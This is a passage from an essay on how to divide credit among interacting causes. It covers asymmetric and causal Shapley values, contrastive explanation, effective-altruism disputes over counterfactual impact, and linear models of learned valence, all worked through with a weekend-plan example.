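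Frye and colleagues wanted to know whether gender affected admission other than through the choice of department. They therefore put department before gender, a form of proximate weighting, although gender influenced department. Gender got almost no credit in the fair data and clearly more in the unfair data. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases, because they gave gender some credit in both.

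This test is useful, but its result depends on a prior judgement that department is an acceptable reason for a difference in admissions. Someone who suspected the university of steering women towards the competitive department would not accept that. The result also depends on which weighting we use, even when the data and the causal relations stay the same. In the fair data, half of all applicants get in. If we reveal first that an applicant is a man, his predicted chance rises from 50 to 62 per cent, so gender gets 12 percentage points. If we reveal his department first, learning his gender afterwards does not change the prediction, so gender gets nothing.

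In the third experiment, a model detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. Symmetric Shapley values spread the credit across the whole recording. When Frye and colleagues ordered the steps by time, the credit for each step fell about a hundredfold after the first 25, because the later steps added little information beyond the first 25.

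They then checked the results by training separate models on only the part of the recording up to each time step. The accuracy of these models closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values. So unlike most ways of dividing credit, this one gives a testable prediction. It predicts how much accuracy we gain by reading further, but not where in the recording the seizure is. A seizure usually lasts at least 30 seconds, so each recording is either wholly inside one or wholly outside, and no part of it is systematically more informative. If we read the recordings backwards, the last steps would presumably get most of the credit.

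### From shared information to joint value

Frye and colleagues' main argument against symmetry concerns redundant inputs, which contain the same information. In the example of the loan applicants for whom a job and a bank account always go together, suppose that people have accounts because their employers open them. If the values of absent inputs are drawn from matching applicants, knowing either input raises the model's expected output from 0.5 to 1. Symmetry gives each input 0.25, while distal weighting gives the job 0.5 and the account nothing. The distal weighting seems to explain the output better if the account is only a by-product of the job.

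In any order of two ingredients, the first gets its stand-alone value and the last gets its removal loss. If the ingredients duplicate each other, each gets more credit by coming first than by coming last, because it is worth a lot alone and removing it loses little. The reverse is true if they are worth more together than separately. Northcott's two lightning bolts are the extreme case, where whichever bolt we put first gets no credit and the other gets credit for the entire reaction.

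In the weekend example, if an absent ingredient is removed from the plan, putting the coast first gives the coast 2 and the friend 7. Distal weighting is supposed to favour root causes, but here it gives the coast, the root cause, the smallest share in the permitted range.

A defender could reply that 2 is too little because it ignores what the coast did to bring the friend along. Suppose that choosing the coast makes the friend 50 per cent likely to come. Knowing only that the person has chosen the coast, we should then expect the weekend to be worth

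½ × 9 + ½ × 2 = 5.5.

The coast gets 5.5, and the friend gets the other 3.5 for actually turning up. If choosing the coast makes the friend certain to come, the coast gets all 9 and the friend gets 0. (These figures keep the empty plan at 0. Frye and colleagues' method would start from the average over all weekends.)

Counting the coast's influence in this way changes the value function as well as the order. If the friend comes with probability p once the person has chosen the coast, the coast by itself is worth 2 + 7p and the surplus is 6 − 7p, so a stronger link leaves less surplus to divide. When the friend is certain to come, the surplus is −1, and the two ingredients are partly redundant, like the job and the bank account.

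So the reply works best where little of the original problem is left. When the causal link is weak, it gives a peculiar result. If choosing the coast has no influence on whether the friend comes, neither ingredient comes before the other, the orders get equal weight again, and the coast gets 5. If choosing the coast makes the friend 1 per cent likely to come, the coast gets only 2.07. It loses almost 3 units of credit by being very slightly responsible for the friend's visit, and doesn't get back to 5 until p reaches 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

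### Choosing the coast and learning that someone chose it

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of jump in a model that returns 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common and the output is 1, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If we also assume that the first input causes the second, but with zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, even though the model and the data are unchanged.

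Heskes and colleagues thought they could respect causal order without giving up symmetry. Their causal Shapley values still weight all orders equally but calculate v(S) differently, as the model's expected output when we intervene to set the inputs in S to their actual values, instead of merely observing that they have those values.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with the example of a lawn sprinkler. If we observe that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, we learn something about the season, and therefore about the chance that it rained. If we turn the sprinkler on for ten minutes ourselves, we learn nothing about either, because the season no longer determines how long it runs.

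The same difference could arise in the weekend example if the coast has no influence on the friend, but a sunny forecast makes the person more likely to choose the coast and the friend more likely to come. Someone who learns that the person is going to the coast should then think the friend is more likely to come, and might value the coast at 5.5. But choosing the coast on a dull day wouldn't make the friend come, so its value under intervention is still 2. Causal Shapley values can reflect this difference when two ingredients share a hidden cause, but asymmetric values based on observation can't.

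When the coast does influence the friend, at a 50 per cent chance, choosing the coast first adds 5.5. Bringing the friend first adds only 1, because the friend's arrival doesn't make the person choose the coast, and the coast then adds 8. The coast's average over the two orders is (5.5 + 8)/2 = 6.75, and the friend's is 2.25.

| Influence of the coast on the friend | Asymmetric, distal: coast | Asymmetric, distal: friend | Causal Shapley: coast | Causal Shapley: friend |
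|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1% chance of coming | 2.07 | 6.93 | 5.035 | 3.965 |
| 50% chance | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Certain to come | 9 | 0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Causal Shapley values change smoothly, and the coast never loses credit by having more influence, so they are a better way to reward an ingredient for what it brings about. But they divide the surplus by weighting both orders equally, so the sceptic has no new reason to accept an equal split. With no causal link, they give the same 5 and 4 as the Shapley value.

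Heskes and colleagues tried their method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects how many people rent bicycles. As a simplified example, suppose the average temperature is 15 degrees over the year and 3 degrees in December, and a model's prediction rises by 100 rentals with each degree. The model doesn't use the season directly. On a December day that reaches 13 degrees, it predicts 200 fewer rentals than average.

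| Method | Season | Temperature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Asymmetric, season first | −1,200 | +1,000 | −200 |
| Causal Shapley | −600 | +400 | −200 |

The top row would be the same for a 13-degree day in any month. The other two rows reflect that 13 degrees is unusually warm for December, but the credit they assign to December differs by a factor of two. In the real data, Heskes and colleagues compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees, for which their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Independent draws gave nearly the same explanation for both days. Asymmetric values put most emphasis on the season, and causal values credited both season and temperature.

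They found some support in psychology for each of the last two. On one theory, people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders. On another, people give most of the credit for a chain of events to the root cause, which is closer to distal weighting. They concluded that the better explanation "may well depend on the context".

### Recent applications and criticisms

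Van de Wiel and colleagues used asymmetric values to study relapse in colorectal cancer. They trained a model on 676 of 845 patients and tested it on the other 169. They measured accuracy as the proportion of pairs of patients that the model ranked in the right order, which would be 0.5 by chance. The full model scored 0.754, and a model without genetic information scored 0.731. The removal loss is 0.023, so by this measure the genes hardly matter.

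Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because genes affect the stage of the tumour, and the stage stays in the model when they remove the genes. The model's improvement over chance is 0.254, and it can be divided as follows:

| Input | Symmetric | Asymmetric, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

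Putting genes before stage raises the genes' share from 51 to 68 per cent. This is a good reason not to dismiss the genes because of their small removal loss, though the symmetric values are already reason enough. The case for the higher figure depends on assuming that genes influence stage. The genetic data mostly measure how active genes were, and a tumour's gene activity can change as it advances, so some of the influence may run from stage to genes. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading their values causally without further assumptions.

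*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) tests several methods on a simple medical problem. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast, which also raises glucose. In the paper's formula, a patient with a reading of 125 almost certainly has diabetes if they ate no carbohydrate, and almost certainly does not if they ate 100 grams. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes, when it is only another explanation for the high reading.

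Martin and Haufe avoid this mistake by adapting asymmetric values to explain the diagnosis itself instead of a particular model's output. Breakfast affects glucose, so it comes first in the ordering. What someone ate for breakfast doesn't, on its own, help predict whether they have diabetes, so breakfast gets 0 and glucose gets all the credit. Causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative value because they explain the model's output, which a bigger breakfast lowers when glucose is held fixed.

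But Martin and Haufe also found that asymmetric values treat chains of causes inconsistently. Suppose exposure to a virus leads to infection, and infection leads to fever. If we predict fever from exposure and infection, exposure comes first in the causal order and gets credit for making fever more likely. If we instead predict exposure from infection and fever, infection comes first, and once we know about the infection, the fever tells us nothing more about exposure. Fever therefore gets no credit, although by itself it would be evidence of exposure, and it is as far from exposure in the chain as it was in the first problem.

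Their own method avoids this by always including what we can learn from an input when we know nothing else. The credits generally don't add up to the total, so the method can show which inputs matter to a diagnosis, but it doesn't divide anything into shares.

Other recent work has made asymmetric values easier to calculate. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves that a computer can find them quickly in some cases where exact Shapley values are intractable, partly because there are fewer orders to consider. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that calculates both asymmetric and causal values, but the user must supply the causal order.

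Data alone may not reveal the causal order. Kaddour and colleagues show that reversing some of the arrows in the sprinkler example, so that slippery pavements seem to influence the rain, can produce a diagram that fits exactly the same pattern of statistical independence. We can use common sense to pick the causal diagram in this example, but often not when the variables describe tumours or incomes.

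### Whether the order decides who gets the credit

But suppose we know for certain that the coast came first, and that without it the friend would have stayed at home. Distal weighting gives the coast 2 and the friend 7 if absence means removal. Proximate weighting gives the coast 8 and the friend 1. These splits are the two ends of the original range, yet both weightings use the same causal facts. Frye and colleagues choose the weighting according to the application, using distal weighting for incomes and seizures and proximate weighting for admissions.

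An order in Shapley's formula specifies what we hold fixed when we ask what an ingredient adds. It doesn't have to describe the order in which things happened, so the fact that effects never come before their causes doesn't make distal weighting the only weighting faithful to the facts. In the admissions data, applicants had a gender before they chose a department, but it was still sensible to ask what gender added among people who had applied to the same department.

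It is also unclear whether we should credit each ingredient with the increase that occurred when it arrived. Suppose three committee members must all vote for a proposal, and they vote in alphabetical order. The proposal passes on the third vote, so distal weighting gives all the credit to whoever is last in the alphabet. If the chair had called the names in reverse, the same people would have cast the same votes, but the credit would go to someone else. The order of voting is a fact, but it seems to have nothing to do with how much each vote contributed. A defender can answer that these votes were only ordered in time and did not cause one another. That restriction is fair, but it gives the votes equal weights again, so the method falls back on symmetry.

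When one ingredient does bring about another, a different problem is that the causal order doesn't determine how far back the list of ingredients should go. Suppose an advertisement made the person certain to choose the coast, which in turn made the friend certain to come. Before we list the advertisement, the coast gets all 9. If we list it as an ingredient and count its influence, it comes first and gets all 9 instead. Someone could then add the person who designed the advertisement. In a chain where each step guarantees the next, distal weighting always gives everything to the earliest cause on the list.

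The figure of 9 is still useful to someone who controls the first step. A person deciding whether to choose the coast should expect a weekend worth 9 if the friend is certain to follow. But a friend with a credit of 0 still matters, since the weekend would be worth 7 less if the friend cancelled.

The approach is least helpful when two people or things are chosen for each other's sake. The person may book the coast only if the friend will come, while the friend will come only if they go to the coast. Each choice depends on the other, so neither comes first. Plans whose parts are worth much more together are often made this way. When ingredients influence each other, Heskes and colleagues treat them symmetrically, which again gives both orders equal weight.

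## Fixing the answer by the question asked

We can't use causal order to divide the credit when two ingredients depend on each other, and someone who asks whether the coast or the friend made the weekend attractive may not care about the order. They may be comparing the weekend with another plan, and then the answer depends on which plan. A defender of this reply treats the question as incomplete, as Baron and colleagues do when they ask "contributed more what?" The original question has an answer once the asker supplies a contrast (what to compare the weekend with) and a purpose (what the answer is for).

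### Why this and not that

A contrastive explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than another. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* illustrates this by asking why Adam ate the apple. Hunger may explain why he ate it rather than leaving it on the tree, but not why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. On this view, which comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, we always explain a fact in contrast to some alternatives that did not come true, called its foils.

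Specifying which alternatives an outcome is contrasted with can settle a dispute about which cause mattered more. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, considers the claim that the threat of an investment strike by capitalists, rather than politicians' choices, determined government policy in postwar Latin America. Suppose there are 30 possible policies, the threat rules out 5 radical ones, and a minister picks one of the other 25. The threat explains why the policy was conventional rather than radical, and the minister's choice explains why it was this conventional policy rather than another. Neither cause is more important until we say which of these we want to explain.

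The weekend works the same way. The last row below includes the dull colleague again, with whom a trip to the coast is worth −1.

| Why is the weekend worth more than ... | What differs | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| the coast alone (2)? | The friend | 7 |
| the friend at home (1)? | The coast | 8 |
| neither (0)? | Both | 9 |
| the coast with the colleague (−1)? | The friend instead of the colleague | 10 |

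Three of these questions have a single ingredient as their answer, because only that ingredient changes between the two plans. When the alternative plan has neither the coast nor the friend, both ingredients change. The answer is then that the coast and the friend together made a difference of 9, which doesn't determine how to divide the 9 between them.

We can even ask about the surplus directly. If we ask why the coast adds 8 to a visit but only 2 to an empty weekend, the answer is that the friend is there, which is worth an extra 6. If we ask why the friend adds 7 to a trip but only 1 to a visit at home, the answer is that the trip is to the coast, which is also worth an extra 6. Both answers are correct, although the same 6 units all go to the friend in the first and to the coast in the second.

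### How much a cause explains

Northcott (2013), in *Degree of explanation*, turned contrastive explanation into a measure. His earlier formula for a cause's efficacy compared the outcome with the cause and the outcome with some alternative to it. The new one also takes account of what we want to explain. Suppose we want to know why an outcome has the value T rather than F. With the cause, the outcome is A, and with the alternative it would have been B. The degree of explanation is

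|T − A| + |F − B|.

The score measures error, so a cause that explains everything scores 0. Suppose we want to know why a cup of tea is at 23 degrees rather than 0, and someone answers that their team won last night. The tea would have been at 23 degrees even if the team had lost, so the score is |23 − 23| + |0 − 23| = 23. The error is as large as the difference we wanted to explain, so the answer explains nothing.

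Northcott's main example is the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Fine weather and Japan's reluctance to surrender both made a large difference to whether the bombing happened that day, so his earlier formula rates both highly. But the weather explains why it happened then rather than a few days later, and Japan's reluctance explains why it happened in 1945 rather than in a later year. For events like this, the formula uses probabilities. Northcott supposes, for illustration, that bad weather would have had a 90 per cent chance of delaying the bombing by a few days, and Japanese willingness to surrender only a 10 per cent chance. So for the short delay, the error is 0.1 for the weather and 0.9 for Japan's reluctance. The order reverses when the foil is a later year.

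If we ask why the weekend is worth 9 rather than 0, the coast's error is 1, because the weekend would still have been worth 1 without it. The friend's error is 2. Subtracting these errors from 9 gives the removal losses of 8 and 7, so each ingredient explains most of the 9. Northcott discusses a similar case, in which one fertiliser alone adds 2 inches to a plant, another alone adds 4, and the two together add 14. He thinks it is a mistake to treat credit as a "fixed pie" to be divided among causes. When causes interact, several can each explain most of an effect.

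When we use the formula, we have to say whether we are comparing the weekend with a number or with another plan. If we ask why the weekend is worth 9 rather than 2, the friend's error is 0 and the coast's is only 1, because without the coast the weekend would have been worth 1. So the coast seems to explain nearly all of the difference. But if we ask why the weekend is better than going to the coast alone, the coast can't be the answer, since both plans include it.

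The choice of foil also matters when an effect requires both causes. In his earlier paper, Northcott asks whether his brain or his vocal cords are more important for producing speech. If the alternative is having no brain or no vocal cords, the comparison is trivial, since he couldn't speak if he lacked either one. But hoarse vocal cords might impair his speech only slightly, while a major stroke might impair it a great deal. Compared with those alternatives, his healthy brain makes a much larger difference than his healthy vocal cords.

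These relative comparisons can reverse a ranking. Suppose rain would have lowered the weekend's value from 9 to 8, and a quarrel with the friend would have lowered it to 4. Then the good weather made a difference of 1 and the good mood a difference of 5, although losing the coast altogether would have lowered the value more than losing the friend. These differences help in deciding whether to check the forecast or avoid a touchy subject, but they don't divide the 9.

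### Answering the question or replacing it

People who ask about causes almost always have some contrast in mind. Northcott notes that we call a gas leak a more important cause of a fire than oxygen because we are comparing the fire with normal situations, which have oxygen but no leak. Likewise, if two people have been discussing whether to invite the friend on a trip they have already planned, and one asks what would make the weekend so good, the context implies a contrast with the same trip without the friend. "The friend" is then the right answer to the question the person meant.

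But suppose someone knows every answer in the table and still asks how much of the 9 is due to the coast. They have already supplied a contrast, an empty weekend, and want to divide the whole difference. More detail about the contrast won't help them. *Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) describes the same difficulty among advertisers who want to know how much each advertisement contributed to a campaign. They have no agreed quantity to estimate, so competing methods give contradictory results. Weitze shows that a causal decomposition gives each cause its individual effect plus some share of its interactions with the others. For the weekend, the coast's share could therefore again be anything from 2 to 8.

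On this reply, 7, 8 and 9 are answers to other questions, and the sceptic is right that the question this person asked has no answer. A defender could say that the person loses nothing, because nobody needs such an answer for anything. Whether that is true depends on what people use credit for.

### What the answer is for

Suppose the friend can come only if the person pays a train fare worth 6 units of enjoyment. Inviting the friend raises the weekend's value by 7, so the fare is worth paying. It leaves the person with 3 units, compared with 2 from going alone. Someone who compared the fare with the friend's Shapley value of 4 would wrongly decide against it. When we choose what to add or drop, we need to know how the total would change, and a share of the total can differ from that change.

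Paying contributors requires shares that satisfy efficiency, but not any particular shares. If a hotel and a guide sell a joint holiday for 9, they could agree on 5 and 4, or on 6 and 3, without either being mistaken about the holiday.

We may be able to blame people for a harm without asking what difference each made or dividing responsibility between them. When two people shoot a victim and either bullet alone would have killed, Kaiserman holds each fully responsible. Petersson argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that when several acts over-determine a harm in this way, each is causally related to it in some way other than by making a difference, and that this relation may make the act wrong.

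### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them measure a donation's impact by what would have happened without it. Sempere prefers the Shapley value because these counterfactual impacts can count the same benefit twice, as they did for Alice and Bob. They can also miss a benefit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a difference to whether we have it, but it would be odd to give neither any credit.

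*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the opposite view against the philosopher Leif Wenar, a critic of effective altruism. It argues that if two people together save two lives, and neither could have saved anyone alone, each should think of their own action as saving two lives. The argument goes back to Derek Parfit, who imagined four people who can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save 10 other people by going elsewhere. If I count my share of the miners as 25, I will stay, and the 10 will die even though the miners would have been saved without me.

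The Shapley value avoids this mistake if we include all five possible rescuers. If I arrive first, second or third, I add 10 lives by going elsewhere. If I arrive fourth, I complete the team and add 100. If I arrive last, I add 10 by going elsewhere or nothing by staying. Averaging over the five positions gives me a credit of 28 if I go and 26 if I stay, so I should go. But the credits differ only because 110 people would live if I went and 100 if I stayed. We needed those totals to calculate the credits, and we could already tell from them what I should do.

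Choosing by share of credit can lead to a bad decision when other people have already decided. If Bob has irrevocably given his $1,000 to the joint charity, Alice's $1,000 will add 15 units there or 10 elsewhere. She should give it to the joint charity, even though her share of the credit would be only 7.5 units. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still "live".

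In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim argues that effective altruists are often in that position, because they are now a large enough group to influence what other funders do. Manheim worries that counterfactual reasoning makes them uncooperative. In one example, three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of developing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. If each team counts only that, their impacts add up to 37.5 per cent of the value of a vaccine, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. All three might then give up on a project that was well worth funding.

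A commenter replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure only for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others are still deciding, the teams should talk and agree on how many of them will try. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected gain after costs is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three. If all three take part, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which is positive, so a team that goes by its credit will join in even though the group would do better if one team stayed out. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that a positive credit shows only that an attempt is better than doing nothing, and that teams should also compare it with other uses of their money. But in this example each team's credit is positive even though, with the other two taking part, the group would gain more if that team did nothing.

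Manheim had called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation, but agreed in this discussion that it is sometimes the wrong tool. A footnote to the post says that the value is unique only after we decide whether to credit groups or individuals. The critics seem right that donors choosing where to give need better predictions of what others will do, not shares of credit. Sempere's point about double counting still matters when a reader wants to add up the achievements that several charities report.

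But predicting the difference a donation will make can be hard. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) criticise charity evaluators for assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one, which they call "myopic marginalism". In their example, a farmer called Mnemosyne wants to move a rock, which takes two people. The first worker to arrive achieves nothing. If Mnemosyne concluded that the next worker would achieve nothing either, she would never hire anyone and the rock would stay where it is.

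Côté and Steuwer recommend looking at what whole groups of workers can do, and say that the Shapley value would in principle give the right estimates. The advice about groups is sound, but following it doesn't require dividing credit. Suppose moving the rock is worth 100 and the two workers charge 30 and 60, so hiring both leaves a profit of 10. Each worker has a Shapley value of 50. A farmer who hired only workers whose Shapley value exceeded their wage would turn away the one who charges 60 and lose the profit.

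Charities that try to change social customs face the same problem on a larger scale. Families in China bound their daughters' feet partly because other families did, and the thousand-year-old custom ended within a generation once enough of them had stopped. Suppose a campaign has to persuade 30 families in a village before the rest will follow. After 29, it looks like a failure, and the thirtieth seems to cause the whole change. Nobody knows the threshold in advance, so Côté and Steuwer conclude that we usually can't calculate Shapley values for such campaigns. The difficulty is that we don't fully know the value function. A donor who learned the threshold could decide whether to fund the campaign without dividing its success among the 30 families.

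### Building the asker into the calculation

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson 2022) tries to make credit in machine learning depend explicitly on who is asking and why. Watson imagines two loan applicants with identical records who both received disappointing credit scores. More education or more savings would improve either score, at the same cost. One applicant wants to go back to school and the other wants to save more, so they need different explanations, but standard methods would give them the same one.

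Watson's method starts with the outcome the asker wants to compare with their own and the inputs they want to hold fixed, which narrow the possible comparison groups. It then calculates Shapley values against each remaining group and selects the group whose results give the asker's best action the highest expected benefit. Watson calls this requirement rationality, adds it to Shapley's axioms, and proves that only one method satisfies them all.

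One test used a model that imitates COMPAS, an algorithm that some US courts use to predict reoffending. Watson compared high-risk defendants with 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but a predicted risk in the lower half, rather than with the average defendant. This comparison widened the gap between Black and white defendants in the credit given to race. Watson then considers a 21-year-old Black defendant who is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 to the defendant if the algorithm is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. The explanations from both comparisons favour suing, but Watson prefers the new one because it makes the defendant more confident that the algorithm is biased, which raises the expected benefit of suing.

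This is a doubtful reason for preferring it. If the ordinary explanation leaves the defendant 60 per cent confident and the new one 80 per cent, the expected benefit of suing rises from 2.6 to 3.8, but only because the defendant now thinks a win more likely, and that belief may be wrong. If we choose a comparison group after seeing which results look most encouraging, we risk selecting evidence that confirms what people hoped. It would be safer to choose the group in advance, by asking which comparison is most likely to improve the decision.

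Even if we corrected this, the asker's beliefs and preferences would affect only the baseline. Watson keeps the symmetry axiom, so anyone who compares the weekend with an empty one would still get 5 for the coast and 4 for the friend, whatever their reason for asking.

### Whether this makes credit subjective

Northcott holds that credit can depend on the question we choose to ask without being a matter of opinion, and calls degree of explanation "an objective relation" between a cause and the thing we want to explain. We can choose to compare the weekend with a trip to the coast alone, but the four values then determine the answer, which is 7.

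A historian can ask why a war broke out at all or why it broke out in a particular week. Its underlying causes will often matter more to the first question and its immediate triggers to the second. The historian's interests determine which question to ask, but how much each cause raised the probability of war is a matter of evidence. Northcott criticises A.H.M. Jones, a historian of Rome, on these grounds. Jones argued that the barbarian invasions were a more important cause of Rome's fall than internal decay, because the decay was partly an effect of the invasions. But an early cause in a chain might raise the probability of an event only from 10 to 20 per cent, and a later one from 20 to 70. The later cause would then be more important, regardless of Jones's interest in the invasions.

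Watson takes a similar position between the view that there is one ideal explanation and the view that all explanations are equally good. Watson writes that each of the different ways to fill in a model's missing inputs is "the right answer to a different question".

This defence works when the question and the facts together leave only one answer, but some clearly stated questions leave more than one. Suppose the hotel and the guide agree on the facts, the contrast and the purpose, which is to divide their income of 9 fairly. The hotel says a fair division is proportional to what each could earn alone, which gives the hotel 6 and the guide 3. The guide says a fair division splits the gain from cooperation equally, which gives the hotel 5 and the guide 4. They have answered the same question differently. They could avoid the conflict by each building their own idea of fairness into the question,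 but then they would be asking different questions and would still have to decide which one determines the payment.

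## A plan valued by a learning system

The hotel and the guide have to negotiate because nothing about their joint holiday determines how to split the 9. But when a plan attracts a single person, a division might already exist in that person's brain. The brain has to estimate how good a weekend will be before it happens, and it might do this by adding up values it has learned for the parts. Someone who could read those values might be able to say how much of the plan's appeal comes from the coast.

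### Valence as a sum over concepts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as part of AI safety research, proposed a model of this kind in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). In the model, one part of the brain produces thoughts, and another gives each thought a number, its valence. A thought with positive valence tends to stay in mind and lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought.

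Byrnes suggests that valence is roughly a linear function of the concepts that make up a thought. If you imagine a teddy bear on your bed, the valence depends on how you feel about that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed. It also depends on which of these you are paying attention to. If w is the learned valence of a concept and a is the attention it receives, then

valence of a thought = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + ...

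with one term for each concept in the thought.

If a brain worked like this, we could say how much credit each part of a thought gets for the thought's valence. Suppose the coast has a weight of 4, the friend has a weight of 3, and each gets an attention of 1. The thought of taking the friend to the coast then has a valence of 7, with 4 from the coast and 3 from the friend. As with Sober's height particles, the contributions come in a common unit and add up to the whole. Taking the coast out of the thought lowers its valence by 4 whether or not the friend is in it, so there is no joint surplus to divide.

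This answer applies to one thought, and the same plan can give rise to many. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym may appeal to you as a way of keeping a New Year's resolution but not as a trip to somewhere loud and cold. If the friend has just phoned and gets twice as much attention as before, the coast contributes 4 to the thought of the weekend and the friend now contributes more, at 6.

Some thoughts seem to contradict the linear model. The more you dislike a political group, the more you may enjoy the thought of fighting it, even though that thought includes the group. Byrnes originally answered that "the group as the target of my anger" could be a separate concept with positive valence, even if the plain concept of the group has negative valence.

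In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote this part of the post and limited the claim to the "valence guess", a learned prediction of the valence to come. If you are cold and go upstairs to fetch a sweater, the guess keeps you going before anything pleasant has happened. Once you have the sweater on, innate circuits that respond to warmth override the guess and set the actual valence, and the brain adjusts its later guesses to match. Byrnes thinks innate social drives can also override the guess when someone enjoys the thought of an enemy's defeat, so the actual valence of that thought need not be linear. Liking the thought of avoiding traffic may not need this explanation, because the person may just be picturing clear roads.

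The revised answer is better because researchers could study the innate drives separately instead of inventing a new concept for each exception. But Byrnes says he hasn't worked out all the details, and he withholds some that might help people build more powerful AI. It is therefore still a conjecture that the guess is linear.

### Which concepts the brain adds up

One reader of the original post objected that Byrnes had dealt with the counterexamples by inventing concepts after the fact, and asked how a privileged set of concepts could arise in a given person. The objection is serious because linearity rules nothing out unless the concepts are limited somehow. We can make any value function linear by adding a concept for every combination of ingredients.

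The choice of extra concept also affects the weights of the original ones. With the weights in any row of this table, a linear sum gives exactly the right value for all four weekends:

| Extra concept | Coast | Friend | Extra concept's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coast and the friend together | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Being at the coast without the friend | 8 | 1 | −6 |
| Seeing the friend without going to the coast | 2 | 7 | −6 |
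| Having only one of the two | 5 | 4 | −3 |

For example, if the extra concept is being at the coast without the friend, a solitary trip is worth 8 − 6 = 2 and the joint weekend is worth 8 + 1 = 9. The table includes both extremes of the original range and the Shapley value halfway between them. The person would behave the same way in every case.

Byrnes replied that the post had not tried to justify the linear model, and that it might only need valence to be approximately linear in some circumstances. Research on animal learning has a similar gap. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* points out that researchers have never really discussed which representations are simple enough to count as "elemental".

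Neuroscience may be able to fill this gap. An analyst can divide a weekend into components in many ways, but a brain either has a separate representation of being alone at the coast or it doesn't. If neuroscientists found such a representation, and none for the combination, they would have a reason to prefer the weights 8, 1 and −6 for that person. That reason would be a fact about how the person's brain values the weekend, and this fact could differ between two people who value all four weekends identically.

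### How training sets the weights

Suppose we know that a brain has one weight for the coast, one for the friend and no others. The weights still depend on how it learned them. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, review a learning rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, which they call the most influential theory in the field. After each experience, the rule changes the weight of everything that was present:

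change in weight = learning rate × (actual value − sum of the weights present).

Byrnes's model updates its predictions from moment to moment, but the simpler rule is enough to show how training affects weights that are added together.

Suppose both weights start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the person only ever goes to the coast with the friend. The first weekend is worth 9 more than predicted, so each weight rises by 0.9. The second is worth 7.2 more than predicted, so each rises by another 0.72. The weights keep rising by equal amounts until they reach 4.5 each and correctly predict 9.

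Different training histories produce different weights, even though the value of each kind of weekend stays the same. In the table, each stage of training continues until the weights settle.

| Training | Coast | Friend | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together only | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Coast alone, then both | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Friend alone, then both | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Each alone, then both | 5 | 4 | 9 |
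| Both together, then coast alone | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| All three plans equally often, mixed | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the person starts with solitary trips, the coast's weight reaches 2 before the friend comes along. The joint weekend is then worth 7 more than predicted, and the rule adds half of this to each weight, which gives 5.5 for the coast and 3.5 for the friend. If the person starts with visits at home, the joint weekend is worth 8 more than predicted, and the weights end at 4 for the coast and 5 for the friend. Training can therefore reverse the ranking of the two ingredients, giving the friend the larger weight even though the coast is worth more alone and its loss would matter more.

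Two features of the rule constrain the division as Shapley's axioms do. When the training ends with joint weekends, the weights add up to 9 because both change in response to the same error. Pearce and Bouton explain that in earlier theories each stimulus had its own error, the difference between the outcome and that stimulus's weight alone. Under such a rule, joint weekends would push each weight towards 9, for a total of 18. The equal learning rates act like the symmetry axiom. If the coast's learning rate were twice the friend's, training on joint weekends alone would give the coast 6 and the friend 3.

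The mixed training in the last row never produces a perfect fit, because no two weights can match all three values. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, notes that the rule is a case of least mean squares, a standard method for making squared errors as small as possible. With small learning rates, the weights therefore settle close to the values of c and f that minimise

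(c − 2)² + (f − 1)² + (c + f − 9)².

The minimum is at c = 4 and f = 3. Each solitary trip is then worth 2 less than predicted, which lowers the coast's weight, and each joint weekend is worth 2 more, which raises it by the same amount. The friend's weight balances in the same way. The brain undervalues the joint weekend at 7 and overvalues the other two.

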